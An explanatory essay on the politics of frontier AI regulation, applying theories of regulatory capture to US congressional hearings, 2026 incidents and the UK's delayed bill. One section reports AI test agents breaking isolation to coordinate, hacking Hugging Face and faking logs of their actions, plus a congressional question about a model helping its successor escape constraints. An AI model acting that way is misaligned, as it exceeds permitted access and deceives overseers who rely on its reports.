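# How legislatures and executives make frontier AI rules under pressure from industry, security agencies and the public

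## Who makes frontier AI rules and who tries to shape them

Frontier AI rules are the laws, executive orders and negotiated commitments meant to bind the few companies training the most capable AI models. In the United States, Congress, the state legislatures, the president and several federal agencies can each make some of these rules. In Europe, most of them come from one law, the European Union's AI Act. Those who try to influence the rule-makers fall roughly into three camps: the AI industry and its investors, officials responsible for national security and trade, and the public and the groups that campaign in its name. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about which camp usually wins such contests. They developed their theories by studying airlines, trucking and liquor laws, and most of the theories apply to AI, though imperfectly.

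### Which companies, and why so few

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Statutes usually define one by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, because legislators can set a numerical threshold for compute but have no agreed measure of capability. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, and some laws put their heavier duties only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above a threshold such as $500 million. Lawmakers want to limit catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large damage, with figures that vary by statute. Laws usually require developers to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for identifying and limiting the severe risks of their models. Stricter laws also require an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether the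 developer follows its plan.

Frontier AI rules single out a few companies partly for practical reasons. Ball (2025) pointed out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that so few firms work at the frontier that a government can follow what they do without hiring a large new staff. Following them also shows officials which capabilities may soon spread. Ball put gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year, on top of falling hardware prices, so an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within twelve months and reaches far more people, some of them malicious. New and dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first at the frontier, when nobody has prepared for them. In addition, only the developer can take primary responsibility for some precautions, such as checking training data for hidden vulnerabilities or giving the government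 a model to test before release.

The choice has drawbacks, which Ball acknowledged. As the frontier advances, a fixed threshold that covers only the largest firms today will cover much smaller ones in a few years, including some that cannot afford to comply. He preferred to regulate the company as a whole, including all its models and internal practices. A rule for a handful of firms also does not control what happens to a model after its release. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These developers often cannot monitor how people use the models, and malicious users can remove the safeguards with little computing power. Ball did not expect any regime to control all AI development and asked only for "a modicum of order".

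### How a bill becomes law, and what a president can do without one

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a federal bill, which then goes to a committee with authority over the subject. Most bills go no further, usually because the committee chair never schedules a vote. If the chair takes a bill up, the committee may hold hearings, amend the text in a session called a markup, and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely, and ending debate over an objection usually takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Neither party normally holds 60 seats, so a contested AI bill needs support from both.

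The two chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Senate can pass taxing and spending measures without the usual 60 votes through a budget procedure called reconciliation, but its rules allow senators to strike provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. To get unrelated provisions passed, members often attach them to bills that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, especially the annual defence authorisation.

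State legislatures follow a similar path, except that a governor signs or vetoes the bill and most states have no equivalent of the 60-vote hurdle. Congress can displace state laws by passing a national law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Once a state or federal law is signed, agencies fill in the details, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, and companies can challenge the result in court. A group that lost in the legislature can therefore try again at an agency, where far fewer people are paying attention.

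An executive order is a president's written direction to government agencies. It is quicker to issue than a statute but weaker, and a successor can revoke it. It can direct agencies to study models, write standards, or set conditions on government purchases, which companies must meet if they want federal contracts. It can bind a private company directly only where the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president that power. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require private developers to report on the largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order cannot by itself appropriate money, create a new crime or override a state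 statute.

A president who lacks the legal power to compel AI companies can still ask them for voluntary commitments. These are public promises by companies to a government, and breaking one carries no legal penalty of its own. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise relies on voluntary agreements with developers to test their models.

### The people who press on the process, and their quarrels

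Companies and investors in the frontier AI industry have different interests in how it is regulated. A developer that sells access to a model through its own servers can meet a duty to monitor customers' use at moderate cost, but the same duty may be impossible to meet for a developer that gives its weights away. Venture capital firms hold stakes in many start-ups and so worry about rules that reach small companies, while a shareholder in one large developer may not mind those rules. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, earn their money by selling processors widely, and they resist export limits that some developers have publicly urged. All of these groups can lobby legislators and give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

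Security officials do not agree among themselves either. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the political scientist James Q. Wilson's collection *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), drew out the finding that federal officials work hard to avoid catastrophe but each agency defines it differently. The Food and Drug Administration feared another thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects, and gave less weight to the deaths of patients who might have lived had a drug come to market sooner. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, feared the bankruptcy of a major carrier and gave little weight to high fares for passengers. One can guess at the equivalents for AI. A defence official might fear fighting with worse models than China's and want few limits on what the military may buy or do with them. An intelligence officer might fear that spies will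 steal a model's weights, and so welcome security mandates on developers that a defence buyer finds slow and expensive. Trade officials at the Commerce Department have to weigh lost chip sales against a rival's military gains. So people can cite "national security" both for and against the same bill.

The public side has the most varied interests. Unions want protection for jobs that AI might take, though construction unions gain work from building data centres. Parents' groups care about what chatbots tell children, which has little to do with the amount of compute behind a model. Safety campaigners focus on catastrophic risk and disagree over whether to ask for disclosure or a halt. Voters' opinions on an issue are distinct from its salience, the weight they give it when choosing a candidate. A legislator can safely ignore a large majority in a poll if hardly anyone in it would change their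 vote over AI.

### Who ought to win, according to the theories

Most later theories of lobbying rest on an argument by the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) asked when a member of a group will pay for something that benefits the whole group, such as a favourable law, if the others will benefit whether they pay or not. If getting the law costs C, its total value to the group is V, and one member receives a fraction F of that value, then that member's own gain is F × V. Paying the whole cost alone is worthwhile for that member whenever F is greater than C/V.

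Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $10 million and saves an industry $200 million, so the cost is 5% of the savings. A company that would collect 30% of the savings gains $60 million and will fund the campaign by itself. If the same savings were split among a thousand equal firms, each would gain $200,000 and none would spend $10 million, so the campaign would never happen unless the firms found some way to make each other contribute. Voters face a worse version of the same problem.

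Olson also concluded that even a small group buys too little of the common good. Each member stops when its own share of the extra value equals the extra cost, whereas the group as a whole would do best to continue until the full extra value equals the extra cost. Once the largest member has bought what it wants, the others have no reason to add anything. Olson called this a tendency for "exploitation" of the great by the small. If this applies to frontier AI, disclosure records should show that the largest developers carry a share of the industry's political spending well above their share of the benefit, while smaller developers benefit but contribute little. Strong, well-funded public campaigns should be rare, and a few large donors should be funding any that exist.

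The Chicago economist George Stigler built his theory of regulation partly on Olson's point that compact groups of producers organise better than scattered consumers (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. In his account, a political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can offer both. A legislator who denies favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, but gets no equal reward from voters, because the favours would have cost each of them only a few dollars, too little to notice.

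Stigler argued that an industry with enough political power will try to control entry, because keeping rivals out protects its other advantages. It usually won't ask for cash, since newcomers would arrive to share it. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Applied to AI, his hypothesis is that powerful frontier developers will seek rules that hold back newcomers, such as a licence to train large models. It would count against his hypothesis if the strongest developers instead spent their money fighting licences and every other barrier to entry.

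An exemption for small developers in an AI law does not refute Stigler's theory, because he also expected small firms to get more out of politics than their market share would suggest. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

Stigler's evidence was modest. He compared limits on truck weights across the states in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold trucks back. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, which meant that trucks competed less with trains. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. In a second study, he examined why some states licensed occupations such as barbers or architects earlier than others. Only nine of the 22 estimated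 effects were statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A reassessment in ProMarket for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with the famous line about acquired regulation as the main example.

The economist Sam Peltzman defended a softer version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises it as the view that a rule may improve health or safety and still favour big firms. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but the cost of compliance led many smaller banks to exit. This version matters most for AI because it recognises that a safety law can be well-intentioned and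 useful while also benefiting incumbents.

Wilson thought the story of capture by industry was far too simple. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2013) quotes him as observing that if airlines try to capture their regulator, one should expect professors to try to capture the National Science Foundation. Any organised group with a stake will try to do the same. He proposed sorting policies by who bears the burden and who benefits, and expecting a different kind of politics in each case. The examples in the table come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

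| | Benefits spread over many people | Benefits concentrated on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread over many people** | Majoritarian politics (increases in welfare) | Client politics (rivers and harbours projects) |
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) |

A frontier safety law appears to fit Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics, since a few developers pay for frameworks and audits while everyone becomes a little safer. Wilson expected such laws to be hard to pass because the few who pay will fight them, while most people barely notice the benefit. They pass when a skilled advocate, or "policy entrepreneur", rouses the public, often with the help of a scandal or disaster. If this category is right, a frontier safety law should pass only where an identifiable legislator or campaigner has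 championed it and tied it to a public alarm. A law that passed quietly without such a champion would be evidence that it belongs in another of Wilson's categories.

There is a serious case for putting it in another cell, client politics. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 10% for a rival with $200 million. If the rival gives up, the big developer gains a concentrated benefit, while its customers face higher prices or fewer choices. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, drew on Olson and Stigler to argue similarly that laws written for one technology entrench incumbents, and that companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. Exempting developers below a revenue threshold weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a small rival will face the full cost once it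 grows past the threshold. And if Ball is right about thresholds, a law based on a fixed amount of compute can move from one cell to the other without being amended, because it covers smaller firms as the frontier advances.

A limit on chip exports that hurts chipmakers and helps domestic buyers of the same chips belongs in a different cell. It looks like interest-group politics, with organised money on both sides. The legal scholar Peter Schuck raised a deeper objection, which DeLong's review reports. He asked about the common case in which no one knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Frontier AI fits that case almost perfectly. The main benefit of a safety law is a lower chance of an event that may never happen, and nobody has a trusted estimate of how much lower. Each side can therefore put the same bill in the cell that suits its argument. Figures on the actual cost of compliance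 for firms of different sizes, and a record of which firms asked for which clauses, would narrow the dispute.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how both readings could be true. When Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them because they can sell illegally while their legal competitors are closed. Regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer. For AI, the Baptists would be safety campaigners, and the bootleggers would be any developers that expect a rule to hurt their rivals more than themselves.

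The Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* states in its summary that a regulation needs the support of both groups to emerge and endure. A frontier AI law that passed despite the united opposition of developers, and then survived for years, would contradict this claim. Yandle and Wilson disagree on this point, since Wilson's entrepreneur can win without any bootleggers. Yandle's theory is easy to confirm after the fact, because almost any law helps some company and an analyst who looks for a bootlegger will usually find one. A proper test therefore requires a developer's support to be on record before the vote, with a plausible account of what the developer stood to gain.

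None of this explains why a proposal can lie around for years and then pass within weeks. John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that three things develop more or less independently: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists work out among themselves, and the political climate, including elections and changes of government. Occasionally they line up and a "policy window" opens, usually for a short time. Advocates can push a proposal through in that time only if they have already drafted it. Kingdon's theory predicts that a law passed after an AI incident will closely resemble a proposal that was circulating before it, even if the proposal fits the incident poorly. If legislators instead write substantially new rules in response to what went wrong, the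 theory is wrong about AI.

### What it takes to prove capture

Critics of AI legislation and critics of its absence both often say that companies have captured the process. They usually cite Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interest. The definition covers both the writing and the application of a law. It can also cover other special interests, such as, in principle, a union or a campaign group.

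Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges regulatory capture. The accuser must define the public interest specifically enough that someone could prove them wrong. They must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry. They must also give evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Most accusations fail on intent and action because they show only that a company had a motive or benefited. Stigler had encouraged this habit by arguing that analysts should deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's reply that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to succeed.

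Their best illustration is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied public demand for supervision, that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have long cited the letter as proof of capture, but it is only evidence that a man with a stake in the outcome expected capture, and doesn't establish what the commission did. They judge the evidence of industry intent insufficient even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture. They admit that such a high standard of proof may miss some real cases. In the same volume's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter call weak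 evidence an open secret of the field and quote a 1974 complaint about it.

If a legislature drops an independent audit from an AI bill after developers object, anyone who calls that capture under this standard would have to argue that the audit was worth its cost, which reasonable people dispute. They would also need dated drafts that show the change, and evidence of letters, meetings or money that links it to the developers. Finally, they would need some reason to rule out other explanations, such as the governor's budget office objecting to the price or a lack of qualified auditors. By the same standard, a developer's support for a safety law that later benefits it is not enough to show capture.

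Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak from strong capture. Capture is weak when special interests have reduced a regulation's benefits but the public is still better off with it than without it. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common. A legislature that finds it in an AI law has grounds to repair the law but not to repeal it.

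Firms can also capture regulation by getting rules weakened, or left unenforced, against the public interest. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture", and Stigler's followers tended to overlook it. One of their examples is preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies exempted the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws. A national law that overrode state AI statutes and replaced them with little would raise the same suspicion. It might also come from an honest belief that one national rule is better than fifty. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to meet their definition than deregulation by an agency, because voters can punish legislators for it.

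## Getting frontier AI onto the agenda: hearings, inquiries and incidents

Before legislators can pass a frontier AI rule, someone who controls the schedule has to give it time. In Congress that is usually a committee chair, and a hearing is the most public way for a chair to take up a subject. Committees held dozens of hearings on AI between 2023 and 2026, and members responded to the alarms of 2026 with letters, inquiries and a new caucus. By early December 2026, none of this had produced a federal law on the safety of frontier models.

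### How a hearing works

A committee chair chooses a hearing's subject and date, normally announces it a week ahead, and picks most of the witnesses. The rules of both chambers let the minority party call witnesses on at least one day, but in practice the chair usually lets the minority name one person on a panel of three or four, and the minority accepts that. The chair also usually has the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents (*US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, The Rio Times, 2026). On the House Oversight and Judiciary committees, the only limit on that power is a duty to consult the senior minority member.

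Members of the minority party can do little more than request information and testimony. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August, including whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but as Stanciuc pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026), only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. A company that ignores such a letter risks bad publicity but no legal penalty.

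Witnesses at a hearing usually submit a written statement, speak for about five minutes and then take questions from members, who get about five minutes each. The transcript becomes a public record that journalists, campaigners and the drafters of later bills can quote. If a witness defies a subpoena, the full chamber can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, but federal prosecutors answer to the president and may decline to prosecute. Lying to a committee can be a crime even if the witness is not under oath, but it is generally not a crime to make a sincere promise to a committee and later break it.

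A hearing also cannot force an unwilling witness to give useful answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, appeared before a House Science subcommittee in January 2026, a month after President Trump had told him to help draft a national AI standard. Roll Call reported in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) that he would not say what the standard would cover or when his recommendations would be ready. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), he also declined to say whether he and the president had recently discussed the government's purchase of xAI's Grok chatbot.

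Committees sometimes question people in a private, transcribed interview before a public hearing. Questioners can then pursue a point for longer than five minutes, but the public doesn't learn what was said until someone releases the transcript. When three House committees planned to interview Nvidia's chief executive this way in December 2026, Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, objected that an interview "should not replace a public hearing" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

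### The hearings since 2023 and the bills that followed

The first hearing on frontier AI to draw wide attention took place on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported a new agency. In July the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework centred on a licensing body, but it never became law.

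Two years later Altman testified again, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who wanted lighter rules. Altman now warned that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership. The licence he proposed in 2023 was the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler expected powerful firms to seek, so the reversal counts against Stigler's theory, at least for OpenAI. It is weak evidence, though, because Altman faced a sympathetic chair each time, first one who wanted a licensing agency and then one who didn't, and he gave up nothing by making either statement. A record of what OpenAI's lobbyists asked for in private would be better evidence.

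In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed "insight forums" with more than 150 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, union leaders and academics. Closed meetings may encourage franker talk, but they leave no sworn testimony or public transcript to hold anyone to. The group's roadmap of May 2024 recommended at least $32 billion in spending on AI and left the committees to draft any safeguards. The Commerce Committee approved several AI bills that summer, including one to give the government's testing institute a basis in statute, but the Congress ended without passing that bill. The Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper said in November 2026, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," as quoted in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

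The House took the same approach. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed a dozen members to an AI task force in February 2024. The task force published its own roadmap that December. Two months later its Republican head, Jay Obernolte of California, told Axios (2025) that he wanted a select committee on AI. In December 2025, Jeffries set up a Democrats-only commission on AI. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025) announced that she and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on two committees with a claim to jurisdiction over AI, would co-chair it because of those posts. Including senior committee members from the start gives them less reason to oppose a new body.

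The choice of witnesses depends heavily on who calls the hearing. The table gives witness counts for seven events, six of them held by committees. Representative Pramila Jayapal hosted the seventh as co-chair of the Monopoly Busters Caucus, and the witness list for that event comes from News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*.

| Event | Companies, investors and business groups | Other witnesses | What its leaders proposed next |
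|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | 2 (OpenAI, IBM) | 1 academic | A licensing framework |
| Same subcommittee, July 2023 | 1 (Anthropic) | 2 academics | The same framework |
| Senate Commerce, May 2025 | 4 (OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave, Microsoft) | 0 | A bill to waive federal rules for AI firms that apply |
| House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, May 2025 | 2 (Chamber of Commerce, General Catalyst) | 2 from policy institutes | A pause on state AI laws, already in that month's budget bill |
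| Senate Judiciary crime subcommittee, September 2025 | 0 | 3 parents, 1 children's advocate, 1 psychologist | A bill to keep AI companions from minors |
| House Science subcommittee, January 2026 | 0 | 1 White House official | A broad discussion draft in June |
| Monopoly Busters Caucus, 2026 | 0 | 1 former Meta employee, 1 parent, 2 campaigners | A promised federal charter for AI companies |

Nine of the 24 witnesses (38%) came from business. That average means little because these hearings were prominent events rather than a random sample, and the differences between them are more informative. Cruz filled a panel with executives and then introduced a bill to loosen rules for companies. Hawley invited the parents of teenagers whom chatbots had allegedly harmed and then introduced a bill to restrict chatbots. Both men probably knew what they wanted to propose before inviting witnesses, so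 the testimony served more to build support than to find out what the law should be. The choice of which committee handles AI therefore partly determines whom Congress hears.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

Lawmakers were alarmed before anything had gone badly wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected customers because of its apparent ability to break conventional computer security. Members of both parties raised the announcement that month at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable, a less formal event than a hearing. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) quotes Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asking whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Maxwell Frost, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits.

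In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a review published on 26 August, the research groups Redwood Research and METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents also faked records of their own actions. The reviewers found successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, but called the practice small-scale, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its model had hacked anyone. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their agents.

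Then people inside the industry began to speak up. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that the company and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower frontier development to allow more time for safety measures and independent evaluation. Altman and Musk expressed support, and employees made a similar appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, briefed members of Congress.

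Most of the congressional response came in about ten days. On 9 September Hawley told Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face breach. The subcommittee usually deals with disaster management, so its chair evidently has wide latitude over what it investigates. Blumenthal also wrote to Altman that day, Ro Khanna called for a federal AI regulator like those for nuclear power and aviation, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes the policy adviser Sam Silverman, who thought most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Some senators had heard much the same from Bengio and Russell in 2023, before any AI agents had attacked a company on their own.

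Ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to the leaders of both parties on 15 September, calling the incidents "warning shots" and objecting that Congress had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. The next day a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The same day, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards, as Stan reported in *Action, not vacation* (2026).

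Johnson instead cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the recess, which ran through the midterm elections, began a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. A few days earlier, he had told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the industry. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* sets his remarks beside Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China. Cruz and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, doubted the warnings themselves and shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that donate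 to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

It is hard to tell which of these events moved lawmakers, because the independent review, Coxon's departure and Amodei's essay came within three weeks of one another, with an election less than two months away. The breach alone seems not to have been enough, since Hawley's investigation began two months after it. Members of Congress mostly cited the incidents when they explained their actions, perhaps because a past attack was easier to defend as a reason than a prediction.

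The proposals fit Kingdon's account of policy windows fairly well. On 4 June, before the breach, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page discussion draft that included incident reporting and outside audits. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, hoped to advance a bill with Cruz on nuclear and biological threats that AI might enable, although the summer's incidents were all computer intrusions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, came close to Kingdon's phrase when he wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." Since no law passed, Kingdon's theory has not yet been fully tested.

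### The dispute over a select committee

The delay arose partly because no single House committee handles AI. If Obernolte and Trahan had filed their draft as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, because it covered research funding, cybersecurity, schools, workforce programmes and frontier safety. They split it up instead. The House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July, but the safety rules went to Energy and Commerce as the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September and that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

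Several Democrats wanted a select committee, which a chamber creates for one subject and gives whatever powers it chooses. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for one in the Senate on 9 September and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico on 24 September. Luján argued that task forces and caucuses had educated members but could not build expertise or sustain oversight over many years. He promised that the new body would "complement, not displace" the existing committees and cautioned colleagues against assuming that every prediction about AI would come true. Keith (2026) noted in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Luján's letter did not specify the committee's membership or detailed jurisdiction.

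Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and would appoint every committee chair from January. That month Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee on AI, and withheld his vote for party leader while he pressed both candidates for a "day one plan". One candidate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, backed a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chair, wanted to see the specifics. Bernie Sanders, who expected to chair the health, education and labour committee, complained that Congress was "way, way, way behind" but didn't endorse the idea either. Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chair, thought it made no sense to take AI away from his committee and others.

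In the House, Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A chair who loses a subject also loses control over its bills and witnesses, and the attention of people lobbying on it. There is also a less selfish case for keeping AI with the existing committees, because their staff already know the agencies and statutes that a new law would have to fit, while a new panel might spend its first year hiring. Lofgren, who was in line to chair House Science, had named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

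When Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming in 2007, John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce, objected, and the House gave the new committee no power to write legislation. The climate bill the House passed in 2009 came out of Energy and Commerce. A similar compromise on AI would give Congress one place for sustained hearings and investigations, but a broad bill would still have to pass through as many as eight committees. Only a select committee with power over legislation would solve that problem, and it would provoke the most resistance from the chairs of existing committees.

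Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Van Hollen on 1 December. Schumer had not taken a position on a select committee, but his spokeswoman stressed that he was working closely with the incoming committee heads, which suggests he plans to leave AI to them.

House members formed an AI caucus without much trouble, since a caucus takes no power from committee chairs. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus launched on 19 November under George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It is an informal group and can't issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. Its founders plan to endorse and draft bills, and to bring in developers, outside experts and officials to brief members soon after an incident. They also promise members who don't sit on the responsible committees a way to work on AI legislation (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides,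 Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members, which she thought notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, the count is eight out of 29. On the same day, Beyer and two other caucus members published an outline of an AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

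The new majority will be able to schedule hearings, issue subpoenas and bring bills to a vote, which the signatories of the September letters could not do. Passing a law will be harder, because Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and at least 259 House seats, about 31 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that sceptical Republicans might help, but that Trump has bristled at anything that could slow the industry.

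### The United Kingdom's missing bill

British ministers had far fewer obstacles. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It then won a Commons majority of more than 150 seats, and the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme for Parliament, the new government promised to seek appropriate legislation on such models, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

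Developers had voluntarily agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models. That autumn Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he wanted to make those agreements legally binding and the institute independent. By early 2025, however, the government was presenting AI mainly as a source of economic growth, and newspapers reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in step with the new Trump administration. Parliament then fought at length over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work without permission. Kyle responded in mid-2025 by talking of a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation until a later session at the earliest. The original plan, a narrow measure aimed at a handful of developers, now had to wait for a settlement between the technology and creative industries.

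The government had reasonable arguments for waiting. The institute was already testing models under the voluntary agreements, and ministers could fear that a strict British law would lead American companies to release their models later in Britain or share less with its testers. Waiting was also politically easy, because the government could keep saying that it intended to legislate without settling on a text that companies or Washington could attack. Members of the House of Lords could introduce AI bills, as Lord Holmes did, but such bills rarely pass without government support. More than two years after the King's Speech, the government had still not introduced its own bill.

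## Deciding which companies are covered and what they must do

While Congress and the British government delayed, several US states and the European Union passed laws. Anyone who drafts a frontier AI law has to decide which companies it covers, what harm it should prevent, what the companies must do, who checks on them and what the penalty is for a violation.

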